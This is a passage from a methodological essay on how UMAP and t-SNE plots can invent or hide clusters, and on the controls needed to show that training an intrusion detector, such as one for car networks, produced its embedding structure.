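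On another dataset, made of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed between runs by contrast, so two analysts with identical settings could have reached different conclusions. Taking the median of many runs recovered the real clusters. For the Gaussian, Nylund and colleagues had to alter the data slightly before each run. Adding 1% or 5% random noise reduced the false structure without much effect on the usual measures of plot quality. Someone checking a plot of attack embeddings should therefore vary the data as well as the seed, for example by plotting several random subsets.

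UMAP can turn a thin spot in a sample into a gap because of how it treats its network of links between points. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that a version of UMAP with a Gaussian similarity formula is equivalent to spectral clustering, which divides a network where few strong links connect the parts. The equivalence is only approximate for UMAP's default formula, but a method close to spectral clustering would still tend to split a continuous sheet of points where its links are weakest.

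The Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, is a standard test of this. The sheet has no clusters, and a perfect method would unroll it into two dimensions. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found that UMAP never recovered the sheet. For some settings of the number of neighbours, it broke the roll into separate islands, and it also scrambled which points were close together.

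The same can happen with real data. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of plotting 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue, sampled over four months of development. Two methods showed the cells as a continuous path from young to old. UMAP showed separate clusters and lost the path, and t-SNE did so even more.

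The radio-receiver network that Tuononen and colleagues studied may be another example. After UMAP reduced the output layer's activations to five dimensions, the clustering algorithm found 1,176 clusters of about 20 samples each, none with a clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it found 139 clusters, which were easier to interpret because they sat at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise ratio. The team suspected that UMAP had torn a continuous range into pieces, but did not test this directly. The algorithm could also report groups as small as five samples, which makes fragments likely with or without tearing. In the team's two-dimensional UMAP plots of the same network, the range stayed in one piece.

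### How overlapping windows form islands

Traffic data can also form islands because researchers often cut a recording into overlapping windows. If each window holds 100 messages and starts one message after the previous one, consecutive windows share 99 messages and are nearly duplicates.

Suppose each window holds 100 messages, its features are the counts of each identifier, and 25 equally common identifiers arrive at random. Moving the window forward by m messages, up to 100, replaces m old messages with m new ones, so the average squared distance between the old and new counts is 2m(1 − 1/25). This is about 13 for windows seven messages apart and 192 for windows with no messages in common. UMAP's default of 15 neighbours includes the window itself, so each window links to 14 others, nearly always the seven or so on either side of it in time. Real car traffic is more regular, so windows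 with no messages in common would be more alike, but overlap would still make UMAP more likely to link windows that are close in time.

The links therefore join each uninterrupted stretch of recording into a chain, with few or no links to other stretches. If an engineer recorded each attack type in a single session, UMAP could draw one island per type even if the features held no information about how the attacks differ. If the engineer recorded one type in four sessions, that type could appear as four islands. Keeping only a random tenth of the windows would not solve this, because the remaining windows would be about ten messages apart, and a window's seventh neighbour on either side would still share about 30 of its 100 messages.

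People who analyse time series sometimes use this effect on purpose. *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a tool that plots overlapping windows so that similar stretches of a recording appear as clusters, sudden changes separate the clusters, and repeating patterns form loops. *Topological data analysis of C. elegans locomotion and behavior* (2021) applies the same technique to the movements of worms and shows that longer windows separate stretches that cross when the windows are short. Two attacks could therefore look further apart because someone chose a longer window.

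Near-duplicates also cause islands in data other than time series. When de Bodt and colleagues plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, some of the t-SNE clusters contained only a few people, who were parents and their children. The review recommends colouring a plot by information that the method did not receive, such as each sample's time and place of collection. Colouring attack windows by recording session and by time would quickly show whether the islands match the recordings. Using windows that do not overlap would remove the shared messages, but not other similarities within a session.

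### How clusters disappear

Adding a single point can make t-SNE hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew them as two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average position of the others, the plot no longer showed the two clusters.

This happens because in many dimensions the middle of the data is closer to every point than the points are to one another. Suppose each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the centres of the two clouds are 20 apart. The average squared distance is about 4,000 between points of the same cloud and 4,400 between points of different clouds, but only 2,100 between any point and the added point. The added point therefore becomes every other point's nearest neighbour. At a perplexity of 30, about half of each point's total share goes to it, which leaves little to hold each cloud together.

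In the appendix, UMAP was less affected by a single added point, though several could change the shape of its clusters considerably. UMAP's formula may partly explain this. With 15 neighbours, each point's link weights add up to log₂(15), or about 3.9, and the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1. Even if the added point is the nearest neighbour, it accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

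Bergam and colleagues placed these points deliberately, and they needed more of them to damage a plot of real text. Adding 220 points to embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. But something similar could happen by accident, because analysts often replace missing values with the average for that feature. A record with most of its values missing would then end up near the middle of the data.

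t-SNE has the opposite problem with unusual points, which it tends to draw among ordinary ones. Each point's shares add up to 1 however far away it is, so even a very distant point is still pulled towards others. Bergam and colleagues prove that this limits how isolated a point can look in any finished t-SNE plot. When they plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them from fraudsters, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP may well do the same, because it gives every point a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour. An analyst who expects a new kind of attack to form a separate group at the edge of the plot could therefore miss it, especially if there are only a few examples.

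UMAP plots distort some distances because they have too few dimensions to preserve them. At most three points can all be equally far from one another on a flat surface, whereas 65 can in a 64-dimensional embedding. Four equally separated attack types therefore can't be equally separated in the plot. If UMAP placed them at the corners of a square, the types at opposite corners would be 41% further apart than those side by side. In one dataset, Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million small groups of cells whose members were all equally close together or all equally far apart. Both kinds of group were spread out in the same way in the two-dimensional plot.

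*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) shows that this obstacle remains even when the data has clear clusters. It studies random networks in which points in the same cluster are more likely to be linked than points in different clusters. Even if every point is linked to all the others in its cluster, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Two dimensions are therefore too few for a large dataset. However, the theorem is about preserving each point's neighbours, and a plot can get many of those wrong while still showing the clusters.

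The way the dots are drawn can also hide clusters, regardless of UMAP's calculations. When thousands of dots overlap, the ones drawn last cover the others, so twenty RPM windows could disappear under 400 DoS windows. Overplotting can also make clusters look purer than they are. If the plotting program draws all the gear windows last, a region where gear and RPM attacks are thoroughly mixed may appear to contain only gear. Chari and Pachter suspect that this has hidden the mixing of digits in plots of handwritten numbers. De Bodt and colleagues suggest using smaller, more transparent dots and drawing them in random order or with the largest groups first.

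Badly scaled inputs can hide clusters. Suppose the features of each message are an identifier between 0 and 2,047 and the time in seconds since the previous message. A flood might shorten that time by 0.01 seconds, which adds 0.0001 to the squared distance between two messages, while a difference of 100 between their identifiers adds 10,000. UMAP would then choose neighbours almost entirely by identifier, and the plot would not show groups that differ only in timing. If the time were in microseconds, timing would dominate the distances instead.

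This matters for plots that compare a network's input with its embedding. A network's first layer can multiply the time by a large weight, which may make floods stand out. Clear clusters would then appear only in the "after" plot, although rescaling that one input column might have had the same effect.

### Checking the links behind the plot

If an attack type appears in several pieces, or not at all, the cause may be the links or how UMAP arranged them. Precision, which van der Hoorn and colleagues calculate from the links before UMAP draws the plot, helps to tell these apart. It is the share of a point's link strength that goes to its own class. They pair it with recall, which measures whether the links hold a class together.

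To calculate recall in its most lenient form, they first delete all links between different classes. For each point, let T be the number of points of its own class that it links to directly, and let M be the number of points in its class that it can no longer reach by any chain of links. Then

recall = T / (T + M).

Suppose an attack type has 100 windows, and their links form two separate groups of 60 and 40. A window in the larger group that links to 14 others of its type has a recall of 14 / (14 + 40), or 0.26. If a chain of links joined the two groups, M would be 0 and the recall would be 1. One stray link is enough to join them, so van der Hoorn and colleagues also define stricter versions that require more direct links.

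They tried both measures on three well-separated groups of 50 points, using t-SNE. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and the plot broke each group into many small, false clusters. At 5, both measures were perfect. By 149, precision had fallen to 0.37, most of the link strength joined points from different groups, and the real clusters had disappeared.

In another test, they used UMAP to plot 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, divided into eight classes. One run split a class in two by placing another class between the halves, while a second run with identical settings kept it whole. The split class had very high recall, so the links had held it together and the layout caused the split. A different class also appeared in pieces, but its recall was close to 0, so its links were too sparse to join it. A silhouette score computed on the plot was worse for the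 run that split the first class, but it could not be used to tell whether the links or the layout caused the split.

These checks need true labels, so they suit a researcher who wants to test a claim about known attack types. They also examine only the links. A recall and precision of 1 mean that UMAP could draw each type as one cluster, but they don't measure how much empty space separates the types in the embedding.

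### A plot with no visible separation

*Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* shows that plots can leave out a lot of information. Ayub and Majumdar collected 467,057 prompts, of which 24% were malicious, and converted them to embeddings with three general-purpose text models. They plotted the embeddings with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and none of the plots clearly separated malicious prompts from harmless ones.

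They then trained three kinds of classifier on the full embeddings. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Classifier | OpenAI embeddings | GTE embeddings | MiniLM embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| XGBoost | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.731 | 0.730 |

The embeddings therefore contained information that the plots didn't show. Logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary, recovered only a little of it, and the two methods that combine many decision trees recovered more. Even the best result, from the random forest on OpenAI's embeddings, was modest. It would rank a malicious prompt above a harmless one about three times in four, so the embeddings probably had no sharp clusters that the plots failed to show. Its F1 score of 0.867 means little here, since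 a rival detector reached 0.860 with an area of 0.500, which is no better than chance.

The labels in this study were malicious and harmless, not types of attack, but the same reasoning applies to types. Even if attack types overlap in a plot of a detector's embeddings, a probe might still distinguish them.

Ayub and Majumdar tried t-SNE with perplexities from 5 to 50 and kept 15 because it gave the best-separated clusters. Choosing the clearest of many plots favours those in which chance or distortion has widened the gaps. It did no harm here, because they reported how they chose the plot and still found no clear separation. If the plot had shown two neat clusters, readers would have needed to see the others to know whether the clusters were typical.

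The choice of plotting method can have a similar effect. *scArchon*, a framework for comparing models that predict how cells respond to a treatment, notes that the papers introducing these models use different kinds of plot, and that some kinds make predicted and real cells seem to overlap more than others do. It therefore shows PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots for every model.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

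Biologists, who use these methods to look for cell types, have had the longest argument about them. Chari and Pachter argue that two-dimensional plots distort the data so much that they are counterproductive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average dissimilarity between the two sets was above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbours was also less accurate in the plot than in higher-dimensional versions of the data.

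They also object to using the plot to confirm clusters. Common software for cell data builds one network of nearest neighbours and uses it both to find clusters and to draw the plot. The plot will tend to match the clusters even if the network misrepresents the data, so the match is not independent evidence. They warn too that researchers can adjust the settings until a plot shows what they expected.

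Chari and Pachter argue that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary. They trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while roughly preserving the distances between cells. They then measured how well the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant plot did about as well as the other two, and sometimes better.

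Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They added measures of whether cells of the same type stay together. On all three datasets, predicting a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours in the plot was more than 90% accurate with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% accurate with the elephant or a two-dimensional PCA plot. But every method kept fewer than 40% of a cell's original neighbours, so t-SNE and UMAP had evidently replaced many of them with other cells of the same type.

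The cell types in these datasets came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and reached the same conclusion. They convincingly rebut the claim that t-SNE and UMAP are no more faithful to the data than an elephant-shaped plot.

The comparison by Lause and colleagues does not settle whether a plot can show that clusters exist. All the datasets contained cell types, so the comparison tested whether t-SNE and UMAP display known groups, not how often they display groups that are absent. Lause and colleagues also found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much higher in the plots than in the original data, meaning that the plots showed wider gaps between the types than the data did. They took this as a sign that distances in very many dimensions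 are a poor guide to cell types, but it could equally be an example of the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe.

The mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, gave the first proof that t-SNE separates clusters correctly if they are far enough apart in the data. *EmbedOR* (2025) proves a similar result for a modified method that uses a different distance, assuming that the points are spread evenly over well-separated pieces. Both results show that clusters in the data will appear in the plot, but a reader of a published plot needs to know whether clusters in the plot exist in the data. Many real datasets also may not meet the conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Zhirong Yang, Chen and Corander, who found clustered datasets that fail Arora and colleagues' condition and that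 t-SNE did not display well even after some tuning.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances, advise against calculating anything from them, and say that researchers should confirm any finding in the original data. The two sides still disagree about whether the plots are worth making at all. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still describes the methods as controversial, partly because they can exaggerate differences between clusters.

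### What a plot can support

The review by de Bodt and colleagues has 21 authors, including McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, and Kobak, who co-wrote the reply. They defend the plots as a way to explore data but write that the plots "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data". They also advise against clustering the two-dimensional coordinates. Sohoni and colleagues clustered after UMAP, and Yang, Steinhardt and Hu after t-SNE, but both teams checked the clusters against true labels, so their conclusions did not depend on how the plots looked.

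A plot coloured by attack type provides some evidence, because ordinary UMAP does not use the type labels. It may create false gaps between islands, but it cannot use the labels to make the islands match the colours. If each type fills its own island, windows that are close together in the embedding probably share a type, unless the match comes from overlapping windows, separate recording sessions, the drawing order or a choice among many plots. This is evidence that the types can be decoded from the embedding, but much weaker evidence that they form clusters, as the invented detector's high neighbourhood hit showed.

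*Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) is a good example of using UMAP only for display. It sorts 100 cities into seven groups using the full set of features and then plots them with UMAP, so the groups do not depend on the plot. It also measures how many of each city's ten nearest neighbours remain neighbours in the plot, across 54 combinations of settings and seeds. After a correction, the overlap is between 52% and 60%, so the plot is only a rough guide to which cities are similar.

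Plots can also reveal mistakes, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or a feature that should not be there. De Bodt and colleagues mention that accidentally including the sample number as a feature can stretch a plot into an unusually long shape. Including the clock time in the invented detector would be a similar mistake, and someone who coloured its plot by time would probably notice.

A plot can also suggest what to test. Ayub and Majumdar saw no straight boundary in their plots and guessed that decision trees would do better than logistic regression. The plots were weak evidence for this, since t-SNE and UMAP can bend a straight boundary, but the classifiers' scores on held-out prompts supported the guess. An analyst could use a plot of attack embeddings the same way. Suppose the DoS windows form two islands, and the analyst suspects that one comes from floods on a parked car and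 the other from floods on a moving one. Clustering the full embedding would show whether the two groups exist outside the plot. Recording new floods in both conditions would show whether the car's movement explains them.

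## Which controls show that the training produced the structure?

Even if the full embedding has a separate cluster for each attack type, the clusters may come from the input, the architecture or how the data was recorded. Each explanation predicts a different result when one part of the experiment changes, so each needs its own control.

### Raw features

If the attack types were already separate in the input, the same measurements should show that separation when applied to the input. This comparison works only if everything except the network stays the same, including the unit of analysis. Suppose an identifier normally appears four times in a window of 100 messages, and a spoofing attack raises that to 30. A single forged message may look ordinary, so a plot of individual messages would show no group, although a count over the window would reveal the attack. Anyone who compared a plot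 of messages with a plot of window embeddings would attribute to the network a difference that comes from counting.

The network that Frenken and colleagues trained even receives the counts as input. For each identifier in a window, the input gives its share of the messages and its average payload (the data that the messages carry). It also records how often each identifier directly follows each other one. A fair baseline would put all of this into one list of numbers per window. With 25 identifiers, the list would have 675 numbers, 50 for the shares and payloads and 625 for the ordered pairs.

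Large payload values could outweigh the shares, so the numbers need rescaling to a similar range, and the embedding should be rescaled the same way. The scaling should be computed from the training data alone, as in *ST-GAT* (2026), which describes a graph-based network detector, so that information from the test data doesn't leak into the measurement.

Scores based on distance also depend on the number of dimensions, so scores for the 675 raw numbers are not directly comparable with scores for the 64-dimensional embedding. PCA can reduce the raw list to 64 dimensions, but it keeps the directions that vary most and may drop a feature that varies little but identifies one attack type. Scores for both the full and the reduced list are therefore worth reporting.

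A plot and a clustering score are not enough to test the raw-feature baseline, because both depend on distances between windows. If only one of the 675 features identifies RPM attacks, the other 674 can obscure it. A random forest would probably still find it. If a forest trained on the raw features predicts the attack types of new windows almost perfectly, the input already contained the information needed to tell the types apart, even if the raw plot doesn't separate them clearly.

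### Does rearranging the input count as learning?

Someone who believes the claim could object that this baseline is too strict. A network computes its embedding from the input, so the embedding cannot contain information about attack types that the input lacks. With enough data, a strong enough classifier will always do at least as well on the raw features as on the embedding. By that standard, no network would count as having learned anything, even though making structure easier to use is a form of learning.

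Learning can make information already in the input usable by a much simpler method. Suppose two input features can each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. An attack is type A if the signs match and type B if they differ. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with each type on opposite corners, so a straight boundary can classify at most three corners correctly. If a network multiplies the two features, the result is +1 for type A and −1 for type B, and a linear probe on that result makes no mistakes.

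Training is not the only way to make the two types linearly separable. A wide layer of random weights would almost certainly do so too, because it spreads the four corners out in many dimensions. The objection therefore supports a more modest claim, that training made the types easier to separate. A forest on the raw features shows how much information they contain, and a linear probe or clustering method shows how accessible that information was. Crediting training with any improvement also requires a comparison with an untrained network.

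### Untrained networks

The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one, but with random weights. This control is especially important for graph networks, because each layer combines the numbers for a node with those of its neighbours, so the output reflects the shape of the graph whatever the weights are. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) says that even an untrained network can be "a powerful feature extractor", and illustrates this with the social network of a 34-member karate club. In an attack detector for cars, a flood of messages with a single identifier would produce a graph unlike that of normal traffic, and random layers might be enough to separate the two.

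One random network could do unusually well or badly by luck, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

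The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected for multiple tests). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a probe can use words such as "terrible" without the network having learned what they mean.

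To test a trained network, a researcher chooses a score, such as probe accuracy or AMI, and calculates it for the trained network and for B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the B random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. That is about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. Suppose a trained detector has an AMI of 0.80. If none of 20 random networks reaches 0.80, p is 1/21. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. The test takes little compute because the random networks need no training.

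*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three tasks with B = 100. In the first, probes on the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers could still have contained grammatical information, because much of it was already in the representations of individual words that enter the network, and it survived the random layers.

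The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. This time the random versions kept the trained word representations and had random weights only in the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the word representations alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better. A researcher could similarly randomise only some of a detector's layers to find where the separation between attack types arises.

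The size of the difference matters as much as the p-value, because even a small difference can produce a low p-value. If the trained detector scores 0.80 and all 20 random networks score between 0.78 and 0.79, p is 0.048, but training has raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02.

Running the test on many layers or with many scores also recreates the salmon problem. With 10 independent tests and 20 random networks (B = 20), the chance of at least one p-value of 0.048 is about 39% even if training did nothing. A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 and requires at least 199 random networks.

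The paper also suggests comparing a network's activations with randomly rotated versions of them. This would not help here, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the silhouette and neighbour scores would stay the same. A linear probe could adjust its weights to compensate for the rotation.

### Shuffled training labels

A trained network may beat every untrained one without having learned anything from the difference between attacks and normal traffic, because training on almost any labels adjusts a network to its data. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained image networks on random labels. They proved that, for two common kinds of network, the weights still align with the directions in which the data vary most. The networks then learned new tasks faster than networks that started from scratch,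 even after the team accounted for simple effects such as the size of the weights.

Training on meaningless labels might make attack types easier to separate if those types account for much of the variation in the traffic. To test this, a researcher can shuffle the "attack" and "normal" labels among the training windows, retrain the same architecture, and score the attack types as before. If the types separate just as well, the real labels did not cause the separation.

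The shuffled run must repeat, with the shuffled labels, every step that used the original labels. Frenken and colleagues, for example, trained a separate network on normal windows only, then used it to choose which normal windows the classifier would receive. Reusing that selection would bring some information from the real labels into the shuffled run. The researcher should also report how well the network fitted the shuffled labels, since a network that failed to fit them may have changed little from its random starting point.

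A poor score after shuffling is harder to interpret. Maennel and colleagues note that later layers, which include the penultimate layer, can become so specialised for the random labels that the benefit no longer shows. Measuring earlier layers as well would help, as would training on a different but meaningful pair of labels, such as whether the car was moving. If the embeddings from that training separated the attack types equally well, the separation would not depend on learning to detect attacks.

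### Control tasks for the probe

A probe learns from labels, so its accuracy may also come largely from what the probe itself learned, rather than from structure in the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify which of 45 parts of speech a word is from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They compared this with a control task, in which they gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is their term for a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

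A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on real parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorising. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

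Control tasks can also reveal a difference that comparing accuracy with an untrained network misses. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the former and 31.4 on the latter. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

For attack data, the recording could replace the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how to adapt the idea.

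This 2026 paper trained probes on internal states from different positions in a language model's reasoning. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position.

Suppose there are 40 recordings, ten of each attack type. A researcher could give each one a random type, train a probe on half of each recording's windows, and test it on the other half. If the probe scored 95% on the real types and 90% on the random ones, recognising the recording could explain most of its success. The second control, shuffling types within each recording, works only if a recording contains several types, because shuffling a single type changes nothing.

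Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they do not resemble real language, because they always give a word like "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it seem the least selective probe, but other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the representation, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

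The second criticism matters less for attack data. If a probe can predict recordings' random labels, it may have memorised the recordings, or the embedding may make each one easy to identify. Either way, a high score on the real attack types might have little to do with the attacks.

### Splitting by recording

Clustering involves no probe, but clusters can also follow recordings instead of attack types. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, show why splitting the data by time does not solve this. They trained a random forest to classify 1,529 half-second windows as normal operation or one of five attacks. Its average F1 score over the six classes was 0.96 when they shuffled the windows before splitting them, 0.93 when they kept blocks of time together, and 0.88 when they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones.

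Each class came from its own recording, so even the strictest of these splits had windows from the same recordings in both the training and test sets. The forest relied most on the number and total size of the packets in each window, which could reflect recording conditions as easily as an attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on how separable the attacks are. They say confirming the results would require recordings that each contain several classes.

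A better split keeps whole recordings out of training. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared this split with a random split of network connections. In one comparison, the random split raised the share of attacks detected from 79.65% to 93.65%, but the average F1 score hardly changed because false alarms also rose. Mixing recordings can therefore affect the results without changing an overall score much.

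Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, held out whole attack campaigns. On the widely used CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the best F1 score for separating attacks from normal traffic fell from 0.997 with a random split to 0.596 with held-out campaigns. Mixing related traffic across the training and test sets does not explain the whole drop. The held-out campaigns sometimes used different attack tools, and the best score was 0.949 on a version of the dataset with corrected labels and connection records.

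Even this split can fail to expose an accidental clue that appears in every recording. In another dataset, a classifier recognised cross-site scripting surprisingly well, even though the attack usually shows in the content of web traffic and the data did not include that content. Campos suspects that the classifier had learned a quirk of the tools that generated the attacks. Only recordings made with different tools could rule this out.

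Windows should also not overlap, because overlapping windows can be near-copies of each other. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured the effect of overlap on sensor data with random splits. Starting a new window every 20 samples instead of every 2 lowered average precision over the classes by a median of 0.042, and starting one every 100 samples lowered it by 0.256. Larger steps also left less training data, which explains part of the drop. *ST-GAT* avoids overlap by starting each window where the previous one ends.

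For a probe, the test recordings should be new to both the detector and the probe. For clustering, the check is whether windows of the same type group together across recordings. Suppose there are two recordings of each of four attack types, and an algorithm finds four clusters, each containing both complete recordings of one type. Pairing the recordings at random would have a 1 in 105 chance of producing this result. With only one recording per type, four clusters that matched the types would be no evidence of grouping by type, because grouping by recording would produce the same clusters. A neighbour score can apply the same check by ignoring neighbours from a window's own recording.

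### Leaving out a whole dataset

The same problem affects collections that combine data from many sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes on language models' activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. With ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin then merged two closely related datasets and tested on each of the resulting 17 in turn after training on the other 16, and the area fell to 0.912.

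Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For the six datasets with official test sets, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points compared with testing on new prompts from a dataset used in training.

Recognising which dataset a prompt came from would often have been enough to classify it correctly, since six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from features of Llama's activations with 96.6% accuracy. But the drop still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix, so single-class datasets cannot fully explain it. Removing 14 suspicious features barely changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop.

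Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The directions that identified the source evidently overlapped with those that helped to detect attacks. Deleting source information from a detector's embeddings, as an alternative to collecting new recordings, could similarly damage real differences between attack types.

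### Leaving out an attack type

A researcher with four attack types can test whether the detector would also form a cluster for a new type by training four detectors, each with a different type left out. The omitted type must also be kept out of any earlier training and out of decisions about settings. The researcher then adds the omitted type's windows to the embedding and measures whether they group together and apart from the other types.

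Most studies of this kind measure only detection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) left out one attack type at a time on the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Its results agreed with earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues, who found that detectors catch most unfamiliar types but miss some whose features differ markedly from those of the training attacks. A classifier can detect a new attack type without grouping its examples together, so grouping needs to be scored separately.

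If the missing type forms an equally clear group in the untrained network's embeddings, the detector's training did not help to separate it. If the group is clearer in the trained detector's embeddings, the network has learned features that carry over to an attack type absent from its training data. If the group appears only when the type is in the training data, the embedding may help to sort known attacks but would be a poor guide to new ones.

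### Training on the type labels

The controls so far provide lower reference points. To get an upper one, the researcher can train the same architecture on the attack types and score it on the same test recordings. Suppose AMI is 0.55 for untrained networks, 0.70 for the two-label detector and 0.95 for the network trained on types. Two-label training has then closed 0.15 of the 0.40 gap between untrained and type-trained networks, or 38%. If training on types reached only 0.72, the same score of 0.70 would close 88% of the gap.

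A low upper score would suggest that the windows do not contain enough information to separate the types, or that the architecture cannot use that information. For example, a window with a single forged message may not contain enough information for any network to name the attack. The upper score is not a strict limit, though, because a network trained on types may overfit and do worse on new recordings than the two-label detector.

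### Reading the results together

Raw features sometimes score higher than the trained embedding, and comparing both with an untrained network helps explain why. Suppose a linear probe identifies the attack types with 95% accuracy from the raw features, 93% from an untrained network and 80% from the trained detector. Training has then made the types harder to decode, as Hermann and Lampinen found for properties that a task did not require. If the scores were instead 95%, 75% and 85%, the architecture itself would have made the types harder to decode and training would have recovered some of the loss, but an analyst would still do better with the raw features.

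| Control | Rival explanation | How to read the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features, with the same windows and measures | The types were already separate in the input | Embedding higher: the network made the types easier to separate, through training or architecture. Equal: it passed on existing structure. Raw features higher: it made the types harder to separate, and an untrained network can show whether training was responsible. |
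| Untrained networks | The architecture separated the types | Trained network clearly above nearly all of them: training contributed. Within their range: no evidence that it did. |
| Shuffled attack-normal labels | Any training would have had the same effect | Real labels higher: their meaning probably mattered. Equal: it did not. |
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorised the answers | High on real types and low on random labels: the embedding probably helped. High on both: the probe may have recognised recordings. |
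| Split by recording, without overlapping windows | The clusters are recording sessions | Types still group across recordings: sessions alone cannot explain the clusters. Score collapses: much of the structure probably came from the sessions. |
| One attack type left out of training | The structure covers only familiar attacks | Missing type forms a clearer group than in untrained networks: the learned features carry over. It mixes with other traffic: the embedding would not reveal it as a new type. |
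| Training on the type labels | The data or the architecture limits the score | Much higher than the two-label detector: two labels left much of the structure unlearned. Similar and high: two labels were almost enough. Both low: the windows or the architecture may not allow separation. |

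## How well does the car-network result stand up?

The plot of the trained network's embeddings is believable, because the four attack types in the car study should be very easy to tell apart from the input alone. For the same reason, the study is a weak test of whether training on two labels produced the clusters.

### What the network receives

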